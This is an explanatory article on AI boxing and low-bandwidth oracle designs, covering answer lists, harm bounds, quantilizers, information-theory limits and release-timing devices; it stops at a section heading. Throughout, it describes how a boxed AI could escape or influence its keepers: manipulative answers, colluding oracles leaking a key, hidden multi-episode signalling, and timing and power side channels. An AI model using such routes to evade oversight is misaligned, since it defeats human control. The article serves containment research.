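# Boxing a superintelligence through restricted channels: single-question interfaces, recordings and reviewers

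## What does it mean to box a superintelligence, and why restrict what it can say?

AI boxing is a proposal for getting useful answers from an artificial intelligence that its users do not trust. They run the AI on an isolated computer, called the *box*, with no network connection and no machinery under its control, and leave it one narrow way to communicate. The proposal usually concerns a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, whose reasoning people could not fully check and whose plans they might not be able to stop. A boxed AI that is only allowed to answer questions is called an *oracle*.

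But people ask questions because they mean to act on the answers, so a system that can answer can also influence what they do. A sufficiently capable one might use its answers to get things that its users never meant to give it. Much of the research on oracles is therefore about how much the system may say and what it stands to gain by saying it.

### One question about two research projects

Suppose a foundation has money for either project A, a new battery chemistry, or project B, software for running data centres. The foundation owns a boxed AI that judges research far better than its staff do. One of the staff, the *operator*, types in a description of both projects and asks which to fund. The system prints a single letter. The foundation funds that project, and when the results are in, someone scores them and gives the score to the system as its reward, the number it works to maximise.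 The run from question to reward is an *episode*, after which the staff stop or reset the system. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses a similar case with a longer list of projects.

A *channel* is any route by which information passes between the box and the world, in either direction. The operator's keyboard is one and the printed letter is another. A *side channel* is one that nobody intended. For example, if the system takes longer over some questions than others, an observer can learn something from the delay, and might also learn something from the heat or radio noise that the hardware gives off.

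*Bandwidth* is the amount of information a channel can carry, in bits. A channel of k bits can carry any of 2^k messages, so a choice between A and B carries one bit. A page of 2,000 characters, stored at eight bits per character, takes up 16,000 bits.

The foundation may also keep a *recording*, a log of everything the system received and produced, stored where the system cannot alter it. A *reviewer*, either a person or a program, reads that log before or after the foundation acts on the answer. The operator needs only the letter, but the reviewer may see much more, such as any explanation the system wrote for its choice. If a human reviewer reads ten pages of explanation, a person has received ten pages of the system's output, even if the operator saw only the letter.

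### Sealing the box and limiting the answer

Boxing involves two separate problems. One is to keep the system from acting by any route other than its answer. The other is to limit what it can achieve through the answer.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by the computer scientists James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, warns that testing an AI of human-level or greater intelligence may itself be unsafe. Such a system might have reason to tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet, or convince its developers and operators to do something dangerous. Good engineering can block tampering and copying, but stronger barriers don't prevent persuasion, because it uses the channel that the designers left open on purpose. In their later guidelines for containment software, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) likewise list social engineering (getting people to do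 things by deceiving or persuading them) as a separate threat from information leaks and cyberattacks from inside the container.

Even sealing the box is hard. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) relies on keeping several superintelligences in separate boxes but leaves the design of those boxes to others, including the hardware, the handling of inputs and outputs, and the defences against electromagnetic, acoustic and thermal leaks. It also acknowledges that every additional box raises the chance of at least one escape.

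Even if the engineers build a perfect box, the AI can still affect the world through its answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, because that is what the answers are for. In the running example, the system might print B. If Project B goes well, its software could be managing the foundation's own computers three years later, including the one that holds the box, and that software could have a flaw that the system foresaw and the staff did not. This could happen even though only one letter left the box and the operator followed the procedure exactly.

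The story is contrived, and a one-letter answer gives the system very little influence because it can only choose between futures that the two projects already make possible. But the foundation cannot remove this influence entirely and still benefit from the answer. If it were going to fund A whatever the system printed, the answer would be harmless, but the foundation would have no reason to ask for it.

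Armstrong and O'Rourke mention several ways an oracle might gain control, including social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that subtly change the world and lead to the oracle's release much later. Most of these require sentences. The plainest reason to restrict what a system can say is that a system that can print only A or B cannot spell out a threat or describe a bribe. It can still influence people through its choice of answer, and this does not require anything like superintelligence. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe news aggregators as very weak manipulative oracles because they deliver stories that reinforce what readers already think.

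*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats the older argument that isolation guarantees little if the AI is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those of its users. It adds that an oracle's advice can change the outcome the advice is about. This can happen even if the oracle has no hostile aims. For example, a forecast that a project will succeed may bring the project better staff and more money, and so help make the forecast true.

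### From Vinge to the 2012 taxonomy

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued early on that confining superhuman machines was "intrinsically impractical". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) credits the engineer Eric Drexler with the idea that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use such machines' output safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, he wrote, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters.

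Vinge's prisoner argument appeals to intuition, and it relies on the prisoner having years of continuing contact and the freedom to phrase advice. A system that prints one letter and is then reset has neither, so the argument has much less force against the narrow designs that came later. His other objection applies better to them. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition among people would then favour the dangerous versions. He was objecting to rules built into the machine's mind, but a box that prints A or B faces the same commercial problem, because a rival system that writes the whole research plan is worth more to almost any customer.

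The philosopher David Chalmers later asked how to make such a system "leakproof". Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, treated this as the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm while people benefited from the superintelligence.

The main reference is still *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's (2012) peer-reviewed analysis of ways to control an oracle. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Their methods impose physical limits, restrict information or shape the oracle's motives. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes each kind.

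The most familiar limits are physical. In the companion paper's hypothetical setup, the AI is kept in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) containing inert gas or a vacuum. The cage is inside a concrete bunker, perhaps surrounded by explosives that a willing gatekeeper could set off. The AI has no manipulators and little or no control over moving parts. Crude barriers are probably safer here, because a clever system might hack an advanced electronic lock but could not break through a wall without limbs.

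Limits on information restrict what goes into and out of the system. Operators might allow only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would slow down any attempt at social engineering. This protection weakens as operators ask more questions, because each answer can carry part of a hidden message. Richer answers also weaken it. A probability given to three significant figures can take hundreds of values, so each answer can carry more of the message, though operators may then need fewer follow-up questions. Resetting the system after every run prevents some kinds of long-term plan.

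The companion paper rates restricting what goes into the box as less useful than restricting what comes out. A superintelligence could infer a great deal from any question, and its users could not tell how much they were revealing. In the running example, the two project descriptions reveal what the foundation cares about, how its staff write and roughly what technology exists outside the box.

Shaping motives means building a system that has no inclination to do harm. Designers could train it by reward, write explicit rules for it or give it a utility function to pursue, which is a formula that ranks outcomes. According to the companion paper, teaching an AI to behave safely by reward is much easier than writing a formula that would achieve the same thing, but the results are much harder to check than whether an AI follows a given formula. The paper still predicts that most of the gains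 from further work will come from motives, because physical and informational limits are already fairly well understood. It groups those limits as "capability control" and adds "checks and balances" for catching an oracle that misbehaves, such as testing a random sample of its past answers.

According to the companion paper, boxing a superintelligence is worthwhile even if it could talk its way out of any box, as informal role-playing experiments have led some people to fear. The box still closes off some escape routes, because a system without access to factories, for example, cannot build its way out. Its keepers can also add further controls.

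It also argues that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, but could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in the box and answers accurately. This is an advantage, though probably a smaller one than the companion paper suggests. Accuracy is a clear standard for a question about the mass of a planet, but which project deserves the money depends on what the foundation values, and someone has to put those values into the question or the score.

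In current practice, by contrast, developers run leading models as agents that use software tools and often have network access. Research on containment has also moved toward agents. *Containment Verification* (2026) deals with an AI agent whose actions pass through a software layer, and seeks a mathematical guarantee about what that layer will permit, whatever actions the model attempts. Such an agent can affect the world in far more ways than an oracle that can print only one letter.

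### The pessimistic model

In 2017 Armstrong and O'Rourke reduced the oracle's situation to a single choice. The model begins just after someone has asked a question. The oracle then picks one output from the set

$$\{o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n, e\}.$$

Most outputs $o_i$ simply end the episode, but at least one, $e$, eventually leads to the oracle's release. Only release brings the highest possible reward, so $R(e) > R(o_i)$ for every $i$. An oracle that maximises reward will therefore print $e$.

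The output $e$ need not look like an attempt to escape. It could be sound engineering advice or a plausible forecast, provided that printing it would indirectly lead to the oracle's release. Increasing the oracle's reward for good answers does not help as long as that reward stays below what the oracle would gain from release.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. The oracle cares only about reward. Some output would release it, and it can identify that output, since Armstrong and O'Rourke treat it as arbitrarily superintelligent. Nothing gives it more reward than getting out. For example, a freed system might seize control of whatever gives out its reward.

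They do not claim that real systems will be like this. They assume the worst because nobody knows how powerful AI will become, how best to model it, how easily its answers can manipulate people, or how careful those people will be. Any estimate of the risk would rest on guesses about all of these. A design that is safe against the most capable oracle imaginable does not depend on those guesses, and should also be safe against weaker oracles.

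However, a box that fails in the model may still contain a system that is unsure what will work. Suppose the system gets a reward of 1 for an honest answer, 0 for a failed escape attempt and 100 for release. Trying to escape then has a higher expected reward than answering honestly if the chance of success is above 1 per cent. If the reward for release is only 1.1, the chance has to be above about 91 per cent. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle doesn't have to weigh these odds, because it knows that $e$ will succeed.

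The model is also less pessimistic than it looks in one respect, because the only disaster it includes is the oracle's release. If the oracle stays in its box but sends the foundation's money to a project that later poisons a river, that is an ordinary outcome in the model.

A designer who accepts the model can change the reward or restrict the outputs. Armstrong and O'Rourke try to make release earn nothing by rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. To restrict the outputs, they propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle that must choose from an *allowed-answer list*, written $L$, a fixed and finite set from which the designers have tried to exclude every output that would lead to release. For the foundation, $L$ contains A and B, and the staff have to check that funding either project would not lead to release. If the oracle could write a full page instead, they would have to check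 up to $2^{16{,}000}$ messages.

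## How much influence can a short answer carry?

Even with only two allowed answers to check, the staff could misjudge one of them. The number of answers on the list sets a simple limit on how much worse things could then go if the oracle were trying to do harm. The limit is derived here and does not come from Armstrong and O'Rourke, though it closely resembles a known result about quantilizers, a type of AI described later in this section.

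### A limit from the length of the list

If someone secretly replaced the foundation's oracle with a coin, the operator would still believe that each letter came from a superintelligence and act on it. The average harm that would follow is the *baseline*. An adversarial oracle that always prints the more harmful letter can do at most twice the baseline harm, because the coin would have picked that letter half the time anyway.

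The same argument works for longer lists. Let $h(\ell)$ be the expected harm when users receive answer $\ell$, and let $|L|$ be the number of answers on the list. A random draw produces the average of these harms and an adversary produces the largest. If none of them is negative, the largest cannot be greater than their sum:

$$\max_{\ell \in L} h(\ell) \;\le\; \sum_{\ell \in L} h(\ell) \;=\; |L| \times \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} h(\ell).$$

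The right-hand side is $|L|$ times the baseline, which completes the proof.

If the harm in question is a single catastrophe, $h(\ell)$ is just its probability. Suppose that the baseline is one in a million.

| Length of answer | Possible answers | Highest chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 2 in a million |
| 5 bits | 32 | 32 in a million |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 15 bits | 32,768 | about 3 per cent |
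| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | no useful limit |

At 20 bits the formula gives a limit of about 1.05, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. A forecast given as a whole percentage from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so its limit is about one in ten thousand.

If the oracle could be certain of achieving something by choosing between two letters, a coin flip between them would achieve it at least half the time. With a ten-bit answer, a random choice would achieve it with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024.

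Extra knowledge doesn't let the oracle exceed this limit. Suppose it knows some hidden fact $s$, such as which project's software has a serious flaw. The harm from each answer now depends on $s$, but the inequality holds for every value of $s$ and therefore on average. A superintelligence may come closer to the limit than a malicious human would, because it is better at telling which answer would do more harm.

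### What the limit takes for granted

Harm has to be non-negative, so the staff can't subtract the good that an answer does. Suppose answer A does 100 units of good and answer B does 100 units of harm. If a coin flip picks the answer, the average net harm is zero. Doubling that gives a limit of zero, yet an adversary can do 100 units of harm by printing B.

Users also have to respond to a given answer in the same way however the box chose it, so the operator in the thought experiment must not know about the coin. An operator who knew would probably ignore the letter, and the baseline would then describe a different situation. For the same reason, the foundation's past record is a poor guide, even if it has funded hundreds of projects without a disaster. People who think a superintelligence has endorsed a project may spend more on it and check it less.

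The comparison is with a random answer, which can be riskier than no answer. If the foundation would have funded neither project without asking the question, asking it creates new risks, even if a coin flip decides the answer.

The list of possible messages must include every message an observer could distinguish. If the answer is one of two letters, and an observer can distinguish four different delays before it appears, there are eight possible messages.

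Nobody is likely to measure a one-in-a-million baseline directly. As a rule of thumb, $n$ trials without an accident rule out accident rates above roughly $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence, so the staff would need about three million clean trials. In practice the baseline will be somebody's judgement about the options on the list, and any error in that judgement will also affect the limit calculated from it. If the true baseline is one in a thousand, a ten-bit answer has no useful limit either.

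### Twenty answers of one bit

A user who asks twenty yes/no questions receives as much information as one who accepts a single 20-bit answer, because either way there are $2^{20}$ possible messages. This holds even if the user chooses each question based on earlier answers. There are still $2^{20}$ routes through the conversation, and they would all be equally likely if each answer were decided by a coin toss.

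The danger depends on whether the answers can combine. Suppose the foundation makes twenty unrelated grants, each with a baseline risk of catastrophe of one in a million, and a catastrophe can come only from an individual grant. An adversary can raise the risk from each grant to at most two in a million, so the total risk is no more than 40 in a million.

Suppose the staff turn twenty yes-or-no answers into a number and type it into a machine that unlocks with a six-digit code. There are a million such codes, so random answers would open the machine about once in a million attempts. An oracle that knows the code can open it every time, even though no single answer reveals much. Limiting the length of each answer is therefore not enough, and rules for asking several questions must also address how the answers can be combined.

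### Two policies and a coin

The limit is not reassuring when the baseline is high. Suppose a government asks an oracle to choose between two policies. One has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other has none, but nobody in the government knows which is which. Tossing a coin would give a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and following the answer of an adversarial oracle would double that to 10 per cent.

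The adversary has added five percentage points of risk, but the government had already accepted the other five by putting a dangerous policy on the list. The government could eliminate the risk, no matter who chooses, by finding and removing that policy, but restricting the answer to one bit doesn't help it do so.

An honest and well-informed oracle would also reduce the risk to zero, which is why the government might want to ask. Let $p$ be the probability that the oracle is an adversary, and assume that otherwise it is honest and right. The risk from asking is then $10p$ per cent, which is lower than the risk from tossing a coin if $p$ is below one half. The better the government's own experts are, the less reason it has to consult an oracle it does not trust. If they would pick the safe policy 80 per cent of the time, their risk is only 2 per cent, and asking is worthwhile only if $p$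 is below one fifth.

If both policies carried a 10 per cent risk, the adversary could do no more harm than the coin. The full factor of $|L|$ applies only when all the harm comes from a single answer, so random tests mislead most when a long list has one bad entry. Suppose 999 of 1,000 policies are safe and the other has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. A random draw causes a catastrophe only once in 10,000 times, which might look acceptable, but an adversary would pick the bad policy and raise the risk to 10 per cent.

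### The same reasoning in quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used much the same reasoning to design the *quantilizer*, an AI that does not simply choose the best action it can find. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that designers begin with a distribution over actions, perhaps weighting each action by how likely a human is to take it. The system ranks the actions by expected utility, its estimate of how well each would serve its goal, and then chooses at random from a top fraction, such as the best 10 per cent.

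If costs are never negative, a quantilizer that draws from the top 10 per cent of actions has an expected cost at most ten times that of drawing from the original distribution. For the top 1 per cent, the factor is 100. Drawing from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as before, so each action adds at most ten times as much to the expected cost.

The extreme case is an adversary that can choose any answer in $L$. A uniform random draw picks each answer with probability $1/|L|$, but the adversary can raise the probability of one answer to 1, making it $|L|$ times as likely. Free choice among 1,024 answers therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer that draws from the top 1/1,024 of its distribution.

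*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to choosing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is very likely to be safe. But an adversary could find the rotten apple and hand it over, however large the heap. A quantilizer is safe only if it actually chooses at random, so its designers have to trust the program inside. Restricting a system to a short list of allowed answers limits it from outside and doesn't require that trust, as long as the system can't escape the box.

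The trade-off between power and safety looks similar in both designs. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that making a quantilizer more powerful than the model of human behaviour it is built on also makes it more dangerous. With a short answer list, the inequality limits benefits as well as harms. If every answer has a non-negative benefit, the best answer on a two-item list is worth at most twice as much as a random one is on average. A one-letter oracle can't be a thousand times better than a coin at picking the foundation's projects, because a coin picks the better project half the time.

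Quantilizers also share some of the answer list's weaknesses. According to MIRI, they depend heavily on the distribution that designers give them and behave poorly in repeated games. The limit loosens with repetition because ten choices in a row, each from the top 10 per cent, could make a particular sequence of actions $10^{10}$ times as likely. A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* adds that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit. For an answer list, the inequality would still hold in that case but might be useless, because a tiny chance of enormous harm can make the baseline enormous.

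### What information theory can measure

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) studied how much a controller with limited information can reduce the *entropy* of a physical system. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has three bits of entropy, and a system whose state is certain has none.

They compared open-loop control, in which the controller acts without observing the system, with closed-loop control, in which it can observe the system first. If $X$ is the system's initial state and $C$ is the controller's action, their theorem is

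$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C).$$

Here $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the reduction in entropy that the observing controller achieves, and $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction possible without observation. The last term, $I(X;C)$, is the mutual information between state and action, the number of bits an onlooker would learn about the state by seeing the action.

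In the simplest example, a system is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the state, the two states remain equally likely whatever it does. If it can see the state, it flips every 1 and leaves every 0, so the system always ends at 0. One bit of information has then removed one bit of entropy.

A boxed oracle's action is its answer. An answer of $k$ bits can reveal at most $k$ bits about the state of the world so, by the theorem, even an oracle that knows that state perfectly can remove at most $k$ bits of entropy beyond $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$.

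*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, shows why. Across all the cases in which the controller chooses the same action, such as printing B, it behaves exactly like a blind controller that always prints B, so on average it can remove no more than $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ in those cases. Its only other advantage comes from having sorted the cases into groups, which accounts for the $I(X;C)$ bits.

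One bit of information can give a controller more than one bit of extra control, if "extra" means compared with a blind controller in the same situation. *Proof Explained* describes an environment that hides a string of five binary digits. A controller that guesses the string gets the result 00000, but a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000. Suppose the hidden string is one of two possibilities, equally likely, and neither is 00000. A controller that knows which it is can reduce the entropy from one bit to zero. The best blind guess is wrong half the time and leaves an entropy of about 3.5 bits, so the one bit of information lowers the final entropy by about 3.5 bits.

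The theorem still holds because $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the best a blind controller could do from *any* starting distribution. In this environment that figure is zero, which a blind controller achieves when there is only one string to guess. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, makes the same point about how to define the term.

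Information can also multiply influence if the world already contains something like a lock. Suppose a six-digit code protects a panel with a million switches, and a person at the panel has one attempt to enter it. Without the code, the person has a one-in-a-million chance of controlling every switch, which averages out to one switch. An oracle that supplies the code, in just under 20 bits, gives the person control of all million. The gain is far more than 20 switches, but it is still within the $|L|$ limit, because a random code had a one-in-a-million chance of opening the panel and the list contains a million codes. If the oracle could send only one bit about the code, it could at most double the person's chance of getting in.

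The theorem is also hard to extend to a long series of decisions. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version very weak, because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit, while others may break it. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, look at many steps and at rewards instead of entropy. Their environment has $n$ states with $m$ possible actions in each, and an observer starts out knowing nothing about how actions lead from one state to another. Learning the best policy, which lists the action to take in each state, then gives the observer exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits about the environment. With two actions and twenty states, that is 20 bits, though an observer who sees one action in one state learns only a small part of the policy. The result does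 not limit how much harm bad decisions can do.

### Why entropy does not measure harm

Touchette and Lloyd note that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy. If a city is certain to prosper or certain to burn, its fate has zero entropy either way. Choosing between those two outcomes takes one bit, the same as choosing between two colours for a door, so the number of bits doesn't measure how much the choice matters.

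Harm can also increase entropy. If a one-letter answer leads to a war, the course of that war may be far less predictable than the peace it replaced. The theorem limits only how much uncertainty a controller can remove, so it gives no protection against an oracle that causes chaos.

*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis from entropy to convex cost functions, a broad class of formulas for scoring outcomes. Unlike entropy, a cost function can distinguish a good outcome from a bad one, but someone has to choose the function. The $|L|$ limit is more useful to the foundation because it applies directly to whatever harm the staff are worried about.

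### Is a short list harmless?

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it highly unlikely that an oracle limited to answering "yes" or "no" could bring about its release with either word. This seems right for most questions, and the $|L|$ limit supports it. If random yes/no answers would almost never release the oracle, carefully chosen ones can do so at most twice as often. However, an oracle can do plenty of harm without being released.

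The opposing view is that one bit is enough if a great deal depends on it. Suppose people ask which of two plans would better protect the world from dangerous AI, and have already agreed to follow the answer. An adversary doesn't have to persuade them, and it might choose the plan that gives a future hostile AI a better chance. The factor of two still applies, but it is little reassurance if one of the plans would probably end in disaster.

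Both views are compatible with the inequality. People who call a short list harmless are usually imagining a low baseline, while people who worry about a pivotal bit are imagining a high one. To find out which baseline applies, they have to look at the question and at what they will do with each answer, because neither the number of bits nor the oracle's intelligence determines it.

This makes it hard to set a fixed safe length. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. That cutoff might keep out threats and computer code. But the answer "B" is one letter long whether it selects a battery project or a plan for releasing an engineered virus.

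People have the most reason to consult a superintelligence when a decision matters and they can't tell which option is better, and these are often the decisions where a bad choice would do the most damage. Limiting the answer to one bit still helps, because it keeps the oracle from adding options of its own. But the staff need to be able to accept the worst option on their list, since an adversarial oracle would choose it.

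## How would a single-question interface work?

Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth oracle can only pick an answer from the list $L$. A closely related paper, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017), illustrates the design with a question about shares. Suppose the foundation wants to invest some of its savings in one of five companies for a year.

### One episode from start to finish

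The staff begin by listing the five companies and checking that they would accept owning shares in any of them. They also decide when the episode will end and how they will calculate the reward. Then they start the system and give it the list, along with any background information they are willing to reveal.

The system picks one company. A simple program outside the box compares the output with the list, passes a matching name to the operator, and discards anything else. The operator buys the shares. Nobody asks the system another question for the rest of the year. On the last day, someone ranks the companies by how well their shares did, enters the reward, and stops or resets the system.

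Making the oracle choose from a list restricts it much more than limiting the length of its answer. A system free to choose any ten characters, at eight bits each, could send 80 bits of information, but a choice among five names carries only about 2.3 bits. The list excludes few useful answers, because most short strings are gibberish that could not answer the question.

However, the oracle can't learn from the list what the staff want to know. The same five names could go with a question about profits, pollution or the risk of bankruptcy, and the reward determines which question the oracle answers. The staff can describe the reward in a message, but Armstrong thinks a skilled enough oracle could work out what they want without one. The staff could then use the oracle for goals they can't define but would recognise, as long as it can predict how they will score the result.

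### Paying for a good stock pick

If $o$ is the company that the oracle picks and $r(o)$ is the rank of its shares at the end of the year, Armstrong's reward is

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}.$$

Armstrong does not say whether rank 1 is the best or the worst, but the formula only makes sense if it is the best. Otherwise, the oracle would get the highest reward for picking the worst stock. With five stocks, picking the best gives a reward of (5 − 1)/4 = 1, and picking the worst gives 0. He also offers a "starker" reward, $1/r(o)$, for people who mainly want to find the winner.

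| Rank of the chosen stock | $R(o)$ | $1/r(o)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 |

The choice of formula slightly changes the question the staff are asking, so an honest oracle can give different answers. Suppose one company is certain to come second, and another has a 40 per cent chance of coming first and a 60 per cent chance of coming last. Under $R(o)$, the steady company scores 0.75 and the risky one averages 0.4, so the oracle would recommend the steady company. Under $1/r(o)$, the steady company scores 0.5 and the risky one averages 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, so the oracle would recommend the risky one.

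### Why the reward must end with the episode

A system that tries to increase its reward on later questions can do damage through answers that are each harmless. Suppose the foundation asks one question a year for eleven years. This year, naming the best company on the list would give the oracle an expected reward of 0.9, and naming a weaker one would give it 0.6. But the weaker company makes software that the staff use to prepare their questions. If that company does well, the next ten questions will be easier, and the oracle's expected reward on each will rise from 0.7 to 0.8.

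Over eleven years, the honest answer earns a total reward of 0.9 + 7 = 7.9, and the worse one earns 0.6 + 8 = 8.6. A system that adds up all its rewards will therefore recommend the weaker company, and the staff will see only that the stock tip was disappointing. A *myopic* system, which counts only the reward from the current episode, compares 0.9 with 0.6 and answers honestly.

A far-sighted system could also spell out a message over many episodes. With two allowed answers, eight questions can encode one character of text. The system could save its signals for questions on which the two options are almost equally good, where it loses little by picking the slightly worse one. Its record would look like that of a good adviser who sometimes gets close decisions wrong.

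Stopping or resetting the system wipes its memory but doesn't make it myopic. In the discussion under Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a call for good questions to ask an oracle, one participant compared a system that cares only about its own reward with one that cares equally about the rewards of its copies. The two could be almost impossible to tell apart by testing them. The low-bandwidth design assumes the system is myopic, so the staff need a reason to believe this other than resets and tests.

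The staff also need a score by the episode's fixed end, even if the real outcome is years away. Testing a new battery chemistry, for example, might take a decade. The staff could ask a panel of experts for an estimate after one year, but the oracle would then be predicting the panel's opinion. Or they could let the episode run for ten years, but throughout that time the oracle could still increase its reward by getting out of the box.

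### Splitting an answer between two oracles

Suppose the staff don't trust any list longer than 32 items but want to choose among 1,024 projects. They might try to get a 10-bit answer from two oracles limited to 5 bits each, a case Armstrong warns about. They would number the projects from 0 to 1,023 in binary, then ask one oracle for the first five digits and the other for the last five. Project 700, for example, is 1010111100, so the oracles would print 10101 and 11100.

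Neither half identifies a project, so the staff can't fund anything or reward either oracle until they have both. Each oracle's episode is still open when the staff read the full number. If funding project 700 would release the oracles before their episodes end, they both gain by printing the two halves of its number. Together they can choose freely among 1,024 answers, which the limit of 32 was supposed to prevent.

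Two oracles can work together to leak a secret without exchanging any messages. Armstrong describes a woman, Alice, who faces a hundred doors, with a prize behind one and traps behind the rest. Her two oracles want to leak a secret key of six binary digits, or bits, because doing so would earn them the highest possible reward. Alice asks one for the first decimal digit of the winning door's number and the other for the second. Each answer has ten possible values, enough to carry three bits, so together the two can carry all six. The second oracle would finish the key if it suspected that only a few bits were missing, and the first, knowing this, has a reason to start it.

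Armstrong's solution is to rearrange the doors so that Alice faces ten, with ten more behind each and a painted sign behind the correct first door to confirm her choice. She asks for the first door, goes through it, sees the sign and rewards the oracle, which ends its episode. She asks about the next door only after that. The first oracle can't leak six bits with one choice out of ten, and it gains nothing from a leak that someone else completes after its episode is over. It therefore answers honestly, and the next oracle has no partial key to complete.

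For the foundation, this means breaking a large question into parts that it can check separately. It could sort the 1,024 projects into 32 fields and first ask which field is the most promising, but it would have to check that answer before asking about projects within the field. Asking for the first five binary digits of a project number would not work, because the foundation could not check those digits on their own.

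Honest answers can still be dangerous in combination. Suppose $L$ contains five household cleaning products, including bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner. Each is safe to use on a kitchen floor by itself, but bleach and ammonia together give off toxic gas. If the staff ask twice which product to use, there are 25 possible pairs of answers, and two of them could poison someone. Rewarding the oracle between questions removes any motive to produce a dangerous pair, but it might still produce one because each product was the best answer to its question.

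The staff therefore have to recheck the list before each question, taking into account what they have already done. This is still easier than checking every combination in advance. With two lists of 32 answers, they make 64 checks instead of checking 1,024 pairs. With four lists, they make 128 checks instead of more than a million. They also have to be willing to remove an answer that has become dangerous, even if it is the one they most expected to need.

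It is also slow, since four five-bit answers with a one-year episode for each would take four years to deliver 20 bits. Babcock and colleagues' guidelines class a small number of yes/no questions, with the answers securely shuffled before release, as "heavy containment". They doubt that developers would accept such severe restrictions, because anyone who did would fall behind competitors.

### Delays and silence

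A yes/no answer carries one bit only if the operator can't learn anything from when it arrives. Suppose the system can answer after any whole number of seconds from 1 to 1,024 (about 17 minutes). If the operator can tell all these delays apart, there are 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 possible messages, or 11 bits. Ten of those bits come from the timing, and the factor in the limit on expected harm rises from 2 to 2,048.

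The delay before an answer can matter even if nobody decodes a secret message from it. An operator might trust an immediate answer more than one that takes fifteen minutes, and a system that knew this could choose its timing accordingly.

If the system can print A, print B or print nothing, it has three possible messages instead of two. Printing nothing could have a much larger effect than either letter if it leads the staff to call in an engineer, who opens the machine and starts reading its files.

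To keep delays and crashes from conveying extra information, the designers fix the release time and choose a default answer in advance. A separate device with its own clock stores the system's letter and displays it at, say, noon the next day. If no valid letter has arrived by then, the device displays the default and ignores anything that comes later. If the default is A, the operator can't tell a quick A from a slow one, or either from a crash, so the answer conveys only one bit. The default has to be one of the two permitted answers, because a "no answer" notice would be a third message.

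The drawback is that the foundation will occasionally fund project A because a cable came loose. It can limit the harm by choosing as the default whatever it would have done without asking. The foundation also has to keep the operator away from other signs of what the machine is doing. Babcock and colleagues suggest that a system could send messages by varying its computations to shape a graph of its power use. IAI's *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

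One contest entry removed the difference between silence and an answer through the reward. It asked whether an earthquake of a given size would strike a given area within a set time. The oracle got nothing for answering "no" or for running out of time. If it said "yes", it got $1/p - 1$ if the earthquake happened and lost 1 if it did not, where $p$ was a threshold chosen by the staff. If the oracle believes that the probability of an earthquake is $q$, its expected reward for "yes" is

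$$q\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) - (1 - q) = \frac{q}{p} - 1.$$

This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $p$. With a threshold of 20 per cent, answering "yes" wins the oracle 4 or loses it 1, so it does best to say "yes" when it estimates the chance at above 20 per cent. If the release device also displays "no" by default, silence and "no" look the same to the operator and earn the same reward.

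Timing leaks are already a practical problem with ordinary language models. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes earlier work in which eavesdroppers used the sizes of encrypted packets to infer the lengths of tokens, the small chunks of text a model produces. They could often reconstruct the response. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) includes research on three defences: random padding, sending tokens in batches and injecting extra packets. Each weakened an attack, but none stopped it completely. Those systems leaked information unintentionally, whereas an oracle might do so deliberately. But they were also streaming long answers, and it is much easier to hide the size and timing of a single letter that always appears at noon.

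### Scoring questions that have no measurable answer

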